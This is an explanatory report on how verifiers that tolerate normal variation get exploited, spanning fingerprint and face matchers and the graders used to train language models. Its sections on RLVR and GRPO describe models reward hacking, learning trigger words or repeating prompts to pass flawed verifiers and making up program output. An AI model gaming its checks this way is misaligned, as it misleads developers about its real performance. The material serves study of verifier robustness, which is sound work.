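# How tolerance for normal variation makes verifiers exploitable in AI oversight

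## What a verifier tolerates and why

A verifier is any person, program or model that accepts, rejects or scores inputs. Examples include a phone's fingerprint reader, the filter that screens messages to a chatbot, and the script that marks a language model's answers to math problems. Legitimate inputs vary. For example, the same finger is dry one day and damp the next, and two people write the same correct answer differently. A verifier that rejected everything unlike its stored example would be useless, so designers allow some variation, which also lets in some inputs the verifier should reject. This is an old problem in security engineering, and it now affects AI because developers train and select models by verifiers' scores, which pushes the models toward whatever the verifiers accept, including outputs they should reject.

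### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A phone's fingerprint reader stores a reference when the owner first sets it up. At each later touch, it compares the new reading with the reference, computes a similarity score, and unlocks the phone if the score reaches a fixed threshold. Two readings of the same finger are never identical. NIST, the US government's standards institute, attributes the differences to sensor noise and to variation in how people present themselves to the sensor. Its 2025 digital identity guidelines treat the threshold as a consequence of these differences, because someone has to decide how much variation to allow.

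Differences like these, which a verifier should ignore, are called benign variation. They also occur in the answers of language models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of the verifiers used to train these models, gives the example of "1/2" and "0.5". These are equal, but a program that compares strings of characters may mark one of them wrong.

Some invented numbers show what the threshold does. Suppose the owner's readings score 70 on average and strangers' readings score 30, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. Out of 10,000 attempts by the owner and 10,000 by strangers, the reader then makes about this many mistakes:

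| Threshold | Owner refused | Strangers let in |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 228 | 228 |
| 60 | 1,587 | 13 |

The false reject rate is the share of legitimate inputs that the verifier refuses, which is 2.3% at the lower threshold and 15.9% at the higher. The false accept rate is the share of illegitimate inputs that it accepts, which is 2.3% at the lower threshold and 0.13% at the higher. Scores between 50 and 60 form an acceptance margin, which designers accept to spare legitimate users. Accepting these scores prevents about 1,360 refusals of the owner but admits about 214 more strangers. Because the two bell curves overlap, no threshold brings both error rates to zero.

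Plotting one rate against the other for every possible threshold gives a trade-off curve, and each threshold is a point on it. NIST requires a biometric system to accept no more than one stranger in 10,000 comparisons and recommends that it reject legitimate users less than 5% of the time. With a threshold of about 67, the invented reader would meet the requirement but reject its owner 39% of the time. Meeting both targets would take a better sensor or comparison method that separates the two sets of scores further, which would move the whole curve.

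The two error rates have different denominators. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a paper on testing verifiers before training starts, divides the wrong answers that pass by all wrong answers, and the correct answers that fail by all correct answers. The share of accepted answers that are wrong depends on both rates and on the proportion of submitted answers that are wrong. If a grader accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, and 200 of 1,000 answers are correct, it passes 190 correct answers and 40 wrong ones, so about one accepted answer in six is wrong. With the same error rates on a harder set, where only 20 of 1,000 answers are correct, it passes 19 correct answers and 49 wrong ones, so most of the answers it accepts are wrong.

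The names of these errors conflict between fields. In papers on automated graders, a wrong answer that passes is called a false positive. In papers on safety classifiers, which look for harmful content, a harmful message that passes is called a false negative, because a "positive" there is a message that the classifier flags. The term "false accept" covers both cases, since in every domain it means an input that the verifier wrongly lets through. A "false reject" is a legitimate input that the verifier refuses.

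### The acceptance region

A false accept rate describes only the inputs that someone tested. The acceptance region is the set of all inputs that the verifier would accept, whether or not anyone submits them. *On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs* (Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar, 2020) defines it for a classifier *f* as the set of every *x* for which *f* returns "accept", where *x* is a list of *n* measurements, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

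Zhao and colleagues' simplest example uses a single measurement. All the owner's samples fall below 0.5, all samples from other users fall above it, and the classifier draws its boundary at 0.5. It makes no errors on these people, yet an attacker who submits a random number between 0 and 1 is accepted half the time. Zhao and colleagues call the example an oversimplification, since real data rarely separate so neatly, but the mechanism is general. Training penalises a classifier only for misjudging the training samples, so the boundary can run anywhere through empty space, meaning combinations of measurements that no sample has. When Zhao and colleagues divided one measurement from a set of face data into 100 equal bins, 24 bins held essentially no samples from either the owner or the ten other users.

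As a verifier uses more measurements, the owner's samples fill a smaller share of the space of possible values. If the samples span at most half the range of each measurement, they occupy at most a quarter of the space with two measurements and less than a thousandth of it with ten. Face recognition can use hundreds. The acceptance region does not have to shrink as fast, and on the biometric systems that Zhao and colleagues rebuilt, it was usually far larger than the region the owner's samples filled.

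### Near the threshold and far inside

A stranger's finger that scores 52 passes a threshold of 50 but fails one of 60. Passing at 50 is a near-threshold false accept, which the acceptance margin allows. The designers can prevent it by raising the threshold, but this increases false rejects, as the table shows.

A silicone cast of the owner's finger, by contrast, might score 75, above the owner's own average, because the reader compares ridge patterns and the cast has the right ridges. A threshold high enough to stop it would refuse the owner more than two times in three. The cast is a far-inside false accept, and the threshold is not the cause. The reader uses ridge patterns as a stand-in for the presence of a particular living finger, and the cast reproduces the pattern without the finger being there. In practice, one can distinguish the two kinds of false accept by asking whether any threshold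 acceptable to legitimate users would exclude the input.

Verifiers of text can measure the wrong property in the same way. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) audited several verifiers meant to reward faithful explanations of a decision. One judged only the outcome, by checking whether the explanation contained the right decision word. Given pairs of explanations of unequal quality, it preferred the worse one 50.4% of the time, counting ties as half, which is about what chance would produce. Faithful and unfaithful explanations both contain the word, so a stricter check for it could not have told them apart. A 5% rate of noise in the extraction step raised the same error measure by only 4.3 percentage points.

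With neural networks, the problem can arise without clever forgery. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) showed that a very common family of networks, whose outputs consist of many linear pieces joined together, gives arbitrarily high confidence to some inputs far from anything in training. Such a network learns to tell its training classes apart, but this doesn't require learning what belongs to each class. Raising the confidence threshold cannot screen these inputs out, because their confidence is already near the maximum. Networks whose units respond only close to particular points avoid this flaw by giving nearly equal confidence to every class when an input is far from their training data.

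*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) drew a similar distinction between two ways to fool a classifier. An attacker can make a change that flips the classifier's output although a human judge would keep the input in its original class, which means the classifier is too sensitive. Or the attacker can change exactly what the human judge cares about while the output stays the same, which means the classifier is too invariant. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) called these complementary failure modes. A verifier that tolerates benign variation is invariant to things that do not matter, and the silicone cast exploits invariance to something that does. The older distinction matches the one between "near-threshold" and "far-inside" only loosely, because it describes how the attacker changes an input, while those terms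 describe where the resulting input lies, and both kinds of change can produce the same input.

### Training and selecting with a verifier

Most strangers who touch a phone are not trying to unlock it. AI developers, by contrast, use verifiers to decide which outputs a model will produce more often. The terms for this come from reinforcement learning.

A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each available action in each situation. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses the example of a thermostat, where the situation is the temperature of the room, the actions are switching the heater on or off, and the policy is whatever rule picks between them. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is usually the whole response, so the policy is the model itself.

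Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. Lambert's thermostat, for example, earns a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. It starts by switching the heater at random and, over many trials, moves toward the choices that earned more. When a language model is trained this way, a verifier supplies the reward. The model writes several responses to a prompt, the verifier scores each one, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The updated model then writes new responses, and the cycle repeats. After a while, the verifier is scoring responses that its own earlier scores helped produce.

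In best-of-*n* selection, the model writes *n* responses to one prompt, the verifier scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. The model itself doesn't change, and no threshold is needed because the responses compete with each other. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a pass/fail version in which the outcome depends on how often the model is right and how often the verifier accepts correct and wrong responses. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, measured how much the choice of verifier matters, using a small language model that answered about 21% of a set of school mathematics questions correctly on a single try. For 77% of the questions, at least one of 32 tries was right, and an exact grader always picked a right one. A verifier that checked only whether the response had the required format achieved 21%, no better than a single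 try. Even an exact grader whose verdicts Hou flipped at random 30% of the time did better, at 29%.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automated check, such as a comparison with a known solution, supplies the reward. The proxy reward is the score the verifier gives, and the true reward is the score a perfect judge of the intended goal would give. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) relates the two exactly for a pass/fail verifier that never rejects a correct response. The average true reward is the probability of a correct response, and the average proxy reward is that probability plus the probability of a false accept, an incorrect response that the verifier passes. If a model starts with 50% correct responses and 5% false accepts, and training takes it to 40% of each, the proxy reward rises from 55% to 80% while the true reward falls from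 50% to 40%. Training on the verifier's verdicts cannot correct this, because it maximises the sum of the two probabilities regardless of how much each contributes.

The two rewards do not always move in opposite directions. When Hou trained the small model with the format check as its reward, 97% of its responses ended up in the right format, so the proxy reward was close to its maximum. Accuracy also rose, from 18% to 26% in one run and to 22.5% in another, but training with the exact grader raised it to 44%.

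### What published error rates leave out

Testers normally measure error rates on inputs that nobody has optimised to pass. In a biometric test, the illegitimate inputs are other volunteers' fingers or faces. The FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the certification rules of an industry body for login technology, reproduce a warning from the international standard vocabulary that such comparisons do not accurately represent how a system behaves when impostors are present. NIST sets its limit of one in 10,000 for "zero-effort" impostors, people who make no attempt to imitate the owner. The rate does not cover active impersonation, which is one reason NIST gives for allowing biometrics only in combination with a physical device. Zhao and colleagues point out that using the false accept rate to measure security also assumes a human attacker who uses the same camera or touchscreen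 as everyone else. Software can bypass these sensors by submitting inputs directly.

One of FIDO's certification levels permits a false accept rate of 0.01% in laboratory tests with ordinary volunteers, but an acceptance rate of 15%, or 1,500 times as high, for attacks with any one type of fake. Both figures are ceilings, and a certified product may do much better on each.

Tests of AI verifiers have the same limitation. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* cautions that a false accept rate of zero applies only to the cases that the test generated. Gupta and Joshi found that almost every error rate in the studies they surveyed came from a fixed set of outputs, whereas a verifier used in training faces outputs that change as the policy changes. They suspect that tests on fixed outputs understate how often a policy produces false accepts that training can reinforce, but nobody has yet measured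 the gap directly during reinforcement learning.

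## How search finds the wrongly accepted cases

NIST's limit of one false accept in 10,000 applies to a single comparison with a stranger who isn't trying to get in. An attacker can make many attempts, or prepare many candidates and submit the one that scores highest. In training, each verdict also changes what the model writes next.

### Repeated tries

Suppose each attempt has a probability *p* of producing a false accept, regardless of how the other attempts went. The chance that *N* attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one false accept is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With *p* at 1 in 10,000, this gives:

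| Attempts | Chance of at least one false accept |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 5 | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 46,000 | 99% |

A phone that locks after five failures keeps the risk small. Software that can submit inputs without limit will probably get through.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts often aren't. If a stranger's finger scores 30 on the first touch, it will score close to 30 on the next, so ten touches by one stranger are less likely to produce a false acceptance than one touch each by ten strangers. An attacker who sees the scores and adjusts the input can have a higher chance of being accepted than the formula gives.

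An attacker may also need to search only once. Many verifiers always give the same verdict to the same input, so an attacker who needed 10,000 tries to find an accepted input needs only one try to get it accepted again.

### Choosing the highest score

In best-of-*n* selection, each candidate's score is its true quality plus an error, and the winner tends to have both good quality and an error in its favour. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put a limit on the second part. If there are *K* candidates and the verifier's errors have a spread of *s*, the winner's score exceeds its true quality, on average, by at most

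s × √(2 ln K)

This comes to about 2.4*s* for 16 candidates and 3.7*s* for 1,000. Going from 1,000 candidates to a million adds only another 1.5*s*.

The limit assumes that, for a given prompt, the errors average zero over the candidates that the model might write. (A constant bonus for every candidate would inflate the winner's score without changing which candidate wins.) It also assumes that large errors are at least as rare as under a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, but not that the errors of different candidates are independent. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the average overstatement is lower than the limit. Even when all candidates are equally good, so that the error alone picks the winner, it is about 1.8*s* for 16 candidates and 3.2*s* for 1,000.

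When errors follow a bell curve like this, selection still improves the output. Suppose true quality also follows a bell curve with spread *s*, unrelated to the errors. Then half of the winner's lead over the average candidate is real quality and half is error, however many candidates there are.

Far-inside false accepts break the second assumption. Suppose a verifier's errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, but one candidate in 10,000 has a feature that earns it 20 undeserved points. These rare cases raise the overall standard deviation only to 1.02, and a test on a few hundred candidates would probably miss them. But the limit would hold only if *s* were at least 4.7. A search through 10,000 candidates has a 63% chance of including one with the feature, and that candidate will almost certainly score highest if true quality varies by only a few points.

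Afrin and Shihab extend their result to searches that use earlier scores to choose later candidates. They require the errors to keep averaging zero, with the same limit on large errors, whatever the search has already seen. A search that learns which features earn undeserved points, as training on a verifier's scores can, will violate this requirement because it will propose more candidates with those features.

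### Training on the verdicts

A widely used training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares the rewards of a group of outputs written for the same prompt. The advantage of output *i* is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where rᵢ is the output's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. The algorithm makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and outputs with a negative advantage less probable.

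If a model makes four wrong attempts at a math problem and the verifier mistakenly accepts the last one, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The false accept gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and the other three get −0.58 each. These numbers would be the same if the last attempt had been correct, because the advantage formula uses only the rewards. Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

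Training reinforces an accepted output most strongly when acceptance is rare. A single accepted output in a group of eight has an advantage of 2.65, whereas three accepted outputs in a group of four have only 0.58 each. A false accept therefore gets its largest boost on hard problems, where few correct outputs are accepted alongside it. If all outputs in a group receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt, so a model whose outputs all pass stops learning even if most of them are wrong.

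*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) likens this process to natural selection. A kind of answer that earns more reward than the group average becomes more common, so it appears in more groups and is boosted again. A kind of answer that the model never writes cannot spread, because the verifier cannot reward it.

### Random errors

Whether one false accept leads to more depends on why the verifier made the error. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if it depends only on whether the output is correct, as when a verifier flips one verdict in ten by chance. A systematic error depends on some other property of the prompt or output, such as a keyword. When a wrong answer passes at random, training makes that answer more probable, but similar answers are no more likely to pass later than other wrong ones. If it passes because of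 a keyword, other answers with the keyword pass too, and the model can learn to use the keyword.

Random errors narrow the gap between the pass rates of correct and wrong answers without favouring any particular wrong answer. If a verifier rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones, the pass rates are 90% and 20%, a difference of 0.7. Statisticians call this difference Youden's index, or *J*. In Rad and colleagues' mathematical model of GRPO, correct answers come to dominate when *J* is positive, wrong answers come to dominate when it is negative, and neither kind is systematically favoured when it is zero. A smaller positive *J* slows learning but leads to the same end point.

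To test this, Rad and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters from Qwen, a family of open models made by Alibaba, on about 10,000 Python problems. They flipped the verdicts of the unit tests (small programs that check whether code gives the right results) at chosen rates. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems on its first attempt. After training, averaged over five runs per setting, it solved:

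| False accept rate | False reject rate | *J* | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The results change direction at *J* = 0, as predicted. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would eventually catch up with the clean one. At the same *J* of 0.3, false accepts did somewhat more harm than false rejects.

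In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) found even greater tolerance in mathematics. They flipped the rewards of all four outputs for randomly chosen questions. With 40% of questions flipped, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with a peak of 75.9% without flips. At 50%, where the reward carries no information about correctness, training failed.

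*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) explains why flipping a whole group does so little damage. In the example above, the flip turns the rewards 0, 0, 0, 1 into 1, 1, 1, 0, which reverses the sign of every advantage without changing its size. If this happens with probability *p*, the average advantage is (1 − 2*p*) times the clean one. At 40%, it keeps the correct sign and a fifth of its size. Lv and colleagues used a different algorithm, but their flips shrink the average reward gap between correct and wrong answers by the same factor.

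Plesner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to write short Python programs. With whole-group flips at rates up to 20%, its average test score stayed within one point of the clean run's 89.0%, and at 30% it was about two points lower. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, and at 20% the true loss could be as much as 2.9 points. Flipping individual outputs did more harm. At a rate of 10%, the best score was 86.4%, compared with 89.1% for whole-group flips and 90.0% for no flips. Lv and colleagues had expected individual flips to matter less, but these flips can change which outputs rank above others in a group without simply reversing the whole ranking.

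Other models and training set-ups did worse. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model of similar size, collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped 30% of questions, according to Gupta and Joshi. *J* is still 0.4 at that rate, so the theory predicts only slower learning. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) concludes that random errors lead training to a worse end point, and Gupta and Joshi report losses of between 0.2 and 30.7 points in its experiments, depending heavily on the model. Those runs had a fixed length and penalised the model for moving away from its original behaviour. Rad and colleagues' theory allows for a worse end point under such a penalty, because training then settles at a level that depends on *J*, and more steps may not recover the loss. Part of the damage may also come from the lack of a commonly used limit on the size of each update. Restoring that limit recovered about six points in a short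 test.

The MATH-500 result may also be weak evidence about verifiers. A related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, could reconstruct 54.6% of the benchmark's problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, which suggests that it had already seen many of them. Lv and colleagues also tried rewarding their model for phrases such as "First I need to", without checking the answer. The model reached 70.2% before its reasoning grew so long that it ran out of space to give an answer. This reward ignored correctness but came within six points of an exact one, so much of the improvement must come from abilities the model already had. The 40% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many errors a verifier can make when the model has something new to learn.

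### Errors a model can learn to trigger

Real verifiers do not make errors at random. Plesner and colleagues replaced their unit tests with a small language model that read the code and judged whether it would pass. During training, the judge's scores rose while the real test scores peaked at 70.4% and then fell. This result comes from a single run and does not show what the trained model was exploiting.

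Egashira and colleagues designed an experiment in which they knew the flaw in advance and could measure the true reward at every step. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to work out sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly. Each model produced four outputs per question. A deliberately flawed verifier supplied the rewards, while an exact verifier scored the same outputs without affecting training. A full run covered 128,000 outputs, so even a false accept rate of 1 in 10,000 would have produced about a dozen false accepts.

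In some runs, the flawed verifier accepted every correct answer and also any output that contained a particular word. Egashira and colleagues then measured accuracy on 500 new questions:

| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
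| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered scores by three to six points. The trigger words lowered them far more, and "python" left both models much worse than before training.

Using either trigger word was an easier way to earn reward than doing the arithmetic. At the start, the Qwen model got about one sum in five right, so an ordinary attempt earned about 0.2 on average, while an output with the trigger word earned 1 every time. With "Certainly", the models opened with the word and then worked through the sum as usual, mostly correctly. Once nearly all outputs passed, the advantages fell to zero and accuracy stopped improving. With "python", the models learned to write a short program instead of doing the arithmetic, and they made up its output because they had no way to run it. In one example, the model answered −33.05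 when the correct answer was 79.637.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a trigger's "conditional advantage". They compute each output's advantage from the exact verifier's rewards, then average it over the outputs that contain the trigger. A positive value means outputs with the trigger tend to be better than average. For example, if two outputs in a group of four are correct, each has an advantage of 1 and the two wrong ones each have −1. A word that appears only in the wrong outputs then has a conditional advantage of −1, and a word that appears in one correct and one wrong output has 0.

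They then trained OLMo3-7B with 51 different three-word phrases as triggers, one phrase per run. Each phrase already occurred in 5% to 15% of the model's outputs before training. Four of the runs show how frequency and conditional advantage combine:

| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
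| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The first two phrases appear in normal working, as in "add 740.756 to the result." They spread together with correct answers until nearly every answer passed and learning stalled. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but was less than half as common. It dropped out of the model's answers, and accuracy ended close to the level reached with the exact verifier.

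Systematic false rejects were much less harmful, because the models could learn to avoid them. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model switched to Chinese, and OLMo3-7B added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both models improved, though slowly at first.

### Why the initial error rate is a poor guide

"To the result" and "reason step by" appeared in about the same share of initial outputs, so a test before training would have found broadly similar false accept rates. Yet one run ended at 68% accuracy and the other at 2%. A lower initial rate also doesn't guarantee a better result. In the same study, halving the range of wrong answers the verifier tolerated reduced false accepts at the start but led to lower accuracy at the end.

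Youden's index (*J*) does not solve the problem. If a verifier never rejects a correct answer, *J* cannot be negative, so Rad and colleagues' rule for random errors does not predict a collapse, whatever the trigger word. The rule fails because *J* averages over the wrong answers a model currently gives, while training can shift the model toward the wrong answers that always pass. Once every output contains the trigger word, the false accept rate is 100%, even though the verifier has not changed.

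A model has to find the trigger before it can exploit it. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false accept exploitable when the policy can produce it often enough for training to reinforce it. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, the instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote the trigger word "python", and it learned as if the verifier had no flaw. Models that do write the word may still not exploit it if the reward is unreliable, as happened when the trigger worked only half the time. Some properties are also hard to produce on demand. When the verifier accepted any answer whose length fell within a certain range, the false accept rate stayed below 30% in most runs, and the flaw mainly slowed learning.

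Models also don't always learn to exploit gaps in ordinary software tests. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied training with unit tests that let some faulty programs through. Gupta and Joshi report that the leaks raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.2. False accepts did not become more common in any of the three groups of runs, and in one they became slightly rarer. Close to half of the undeserved reward still went to programs with real bugs. A gap in one problem's tests often doesn't help on another, which may be why the models didn't learn a general shortcut.

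## Biometric systems: inputs that match many people

A biometric system uses the same software to compare samples for every user, whereas software tests differ from one problem to the next. An attacker can therefore search for a single input that matches many people. Researchers have found such inputs for fingerprint, voice and face matchers, although the effects on modern face matchers are much smaller than the best-known fingerprint results.

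### How a matcher compares samples

A matcher reduces a sample to a short description called a template. For fingerprints, this is often a list of minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits, with the position and direction of each. For faces and voices, it is usually an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes so that samples from the same person are close together. The matcher compares each new sample's template with the one it stored at enrolment, when the owner set up the device.

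A phone's fingerprint sensor is small and captures only part of the finger. *MasterPrint* (Roy, Memon and Ross) explains that devices often store several partial impressions at enrolment, so that at least one will match whichever part the owner presents later. This prevents false rejects but makes false accepts more likely. A partial fingerprint is less distinctive than a whole one, as *DeepMasterPrints* (Bontrager, Roy and colleagues, 2017) notes, and a new sample needs to match only one of the stored impressions. Each stored impression and each further attempt therefore gives a stranger another chance to get in.

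Biometric papers use "false match rate" for the false accept rate of a single comparison. The verifier compares each touch with every stored impression, so the formula for repeated tries applies even to a single touch. With a false match rate of 0.1% and 12 stored impressions, an impostor's touch has a 1.2% chance of being accepted. Five touches with different fingers make 60 comparisons and have a 5.8% chance. Impressions of the same finger overlap, so the comparisons aren't fully independent and the real figures will usually be lower. They cannot exceed the false match rate multiplied by the number of comparisons.

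Voice systems often avoid this multiplication by averaging the stored samples into one template, according to *Dictionary Attacks on Speaker Verification* (Marras, Korus and colleagues, 2022). Systems with small fingerprint sensors can't easily do the same, because their impressions show different parts of the finger.

### Random inputs against trained classifiers

Some biometric systems use a classifier that has learned to separate the owner's samples from other people's. Zhao and colleagues measured how much of the input space such classifiers accept. When every measurement lies between 0 and 1, the whole space has a volume of 1. The volume of the acceptance region is then the probability that a random input passes:

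Volume = P(f(x) = accept), with x drawn uniformly from [0, 1]ⁿ

They estimated this volume by giving each classifier a million random inputs.

Zhao and colleagues rebuilt systems for four biometrics: gait (30 users, 562 measurements per sample), touchscreen swipes (35 users, 27 measurements), faces (100 users, 512 measurements) and voices (118 users, 1,024 measurements). For each biometric, they trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), a radial SVM, a random forest and a neural network. An SVM places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest samples on either side. The boundary is flat in a linear SVM and can curve in a radial one. The random forest took a vote among 100 decision trees. The researchers set each threshold where the false accept and false reject rates were about equal.

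The table gives the average share of random inputs accepted, with the ordinary false accept rate, measured on other people's samples, in brackets:

| | Linear SVM | Radial SVM | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gait | 24% (16%) | 18% (14%) | 3% (9%) | 20% (21.5%) |
| Touch | 49% (32.5%) | 41% (26.5%) | 23% (21%) | 30% (32.5%) |
| Face | 15% (5%) | 1% (4%) | 78% (3%) | 10% (9.5%) |
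| Voice | 8% (3%) | 0% (2%) | 1% (4%) | 8% (11.5%) |

In 9 of the 16 combinations, random inputs passed more often than other people's real samples. The random forest for faces was the worst case, accepting 3% of other people's samples but 78% of random inputs. An attacker who knew only the number of measurements and their ranges would need 1.3 tries on average to be accepted. The owner's samples filled less than 10⁻⁹⁷ of the space, so almost everything this classifier accepted was unlike any face in the data.

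Some users were much more vulnerable than average. The random forest for voices accepted 1% of random inputs overall, but nearly all of them for one user. Raising the threshold barely reduced the SVMs' acceptance of random inputs, so most of these were far-inside false accepts. Random forests were the exception, because their trees tended to give conflicting outputs in empty regions of the feature space.

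Zhao and colleagues also tested how benign variation affects the acceptance region, using artificial data for 50 users. They increased the spread of one user's measurements from 0.25 to 1.75 times everyone else's. With all four kinds of classifier, that user's acceptance region grew to cover nearly the whole space, while the ordinary error rates rose only slightly. Accommodating a more variable user can therefore make a classifier much easier to attack, and someone checking only its error rates could miss the change.

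Their fix was to give the classifier examples from the empty space. For each user, they generated as many noise samples as there were real ones and labelled them "not the owner". They drew each measurement from a beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1, and shaped it to favour values far from the owner's average. If the owner averaged 0.1 on a measurement, the noise averaged 0.64.

After retraining, the linear SVMs still accepted 11% of random inputs for faces and 6% for voices, but no other combination accepted more than 4%. In six combinations, the acceptance region shrank to almost nothing. Zhao and colleagues write in their introduction that the region was smaller than the false accept rate in 15 of the 16 combinations, but their results table shows 14, with the linear SVMs for faces and voices as the exceptions. The ordinary false accept rate held steady or fell in 13 combinations,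 and the largest increase was five percentage points.

The repair barely helped against a different kind of random input. When Zhao and colleagues submitted images made of random pixels, the network that computes the measurements mapped them all into a tiny region of the measurement space, where the noise samples almost never fell. The radial SVM for faces accepted 9% of these images both before and after retraining, even though it accepted only 1% of random measurements. Acceptance fell to 3% or less in every face and touch system they tested only after they added measurements from random raw inputs to the training data.

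These results concern classifiers trained separately for each user. A matcher that accepts only inputs within a fixed distance of a stored template accepts much less of the empty space. In Zhao and colleagues' artificial data, one such matcher accepted almost no random inputs, although it made more errors on ordinary samples. Many modern face matchers work by distance, so the 78% figure is a poor guide to them. An attacker needs inputs that lie close to many people's templates to get past a distance-based matcher.

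### Fingerprints that match many people

People differ in how easily they match others. Biometrics researchers call someone who tends to match other people a wolf, and someone whom others tend to match a lamb. In 2017, Roy and colleagues showed that an attacker could exploit these differences with MasterPrints, partial fingerprints that happen to match many people. The researchers picked some MasterPrints from a collection of real prints and made others by altering a real print's minutiae step by step, keeping the changes that matched more people.

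Bontrager and colleagues generated complete images, which they called DeepMasterPrints. They trained a neural network to produce realistic partial fingerprints and then searched its outputs for images that matched as many people as possible, according to a commercial matcher called VeriFinger. They had data on 720 subjects, with 12 stored impressions each, and used half of the subjects for the search and the other half for testing. They compared one DeepMasterPrint with the earlier MasterPrints, used singly or as a set of five in successive attempts:

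| Nominal false match rate | One MasterPrint | Five MasterPrints | One DeepMasterPrint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33.4% | 77.9% | 76.7% |
| 0.1% | 6.6% | 30.7% | 22.5% |
| 0.01% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 1.1% |

Lowering the nominal false match rate from 1% to 0.1% reduced the DeepMasterPrint's success rate only 3.4-fold, from 77% to 22.5%. The ratio of its success rate to the nominal rate therefore rose from 77 to 225.

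These multiples overstate what the search achieved, because the nominal rate is for a single comparison and each subject had 12 impressions. An ordinary print could match up to 12% of subjects at the 1% setting and up to 1.2% at the 0.1% setting. By that measure, the DeepMasterPrint did at least 6 times as well as an ordinary print at the looser setting and 19 times as well at the stricter one, so its advantage still tripled.

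A ceiling also keeps the drop in success small. Once a print matches most people, matching more of their impressions doesn't raise the success rate. If the impressions matched independently, success rates of 76.7% and 22.5% would mean that the DeepMasterPrints matched about 11% and 2% of individual impressions, a fivefold drop.

Tightening the rate again, to 0.01%, cut the number of matches 20-fold, to 4 of the 360 test subjects. At this setting the DeepMasterPrint did no better than a single older MasterPrint, though the difference between them is uncertain with so few matches.

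Extra attempts can undo part of the benefit of a strict threshold. In *Evolutionary Methods for Generating Synthetic MasterPrint Templates*, Roy, Memon and colleagues used better search algorithms to build sets of five artificial templates. At the 0.01% setting, the best sets matched 17.5% of test subjects on average, compared with 4.7% for the earlier step-by-step method. Five ordinary prints, with 60 comparisons in total, would match at most 0.6%.

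Charity, Memon and colleagues (2022), in *Diversity and Novelty MasterPrints*, repeated the exercise on a later version of VeriFinger with sets of up to ten prints, using two search methods that reward each new print for matching people the others missed. They also tested ten generated prints that nobody had optimised, which shows how much the search itself adds:

| Nominal false match rate | Ten prints without search | Up to ten prints with search |
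|---|---|---|
| 1% | 54% | 94–97% |
| 0.1% | 6.8% | 33–41% |
| 0.01% | 0.14% | 2.4–2.5% |

A stricter threshold made every attack less successful, but it weakened attacks with unoptimised prints the most. Using search to optimise the prints less than doubled the number of matches at the loosest setting, but multiplied it by about 17 at the strictest. A test with ordinary prints would therefore overstate how much the stricter threshold protects against an attacker who uses search.

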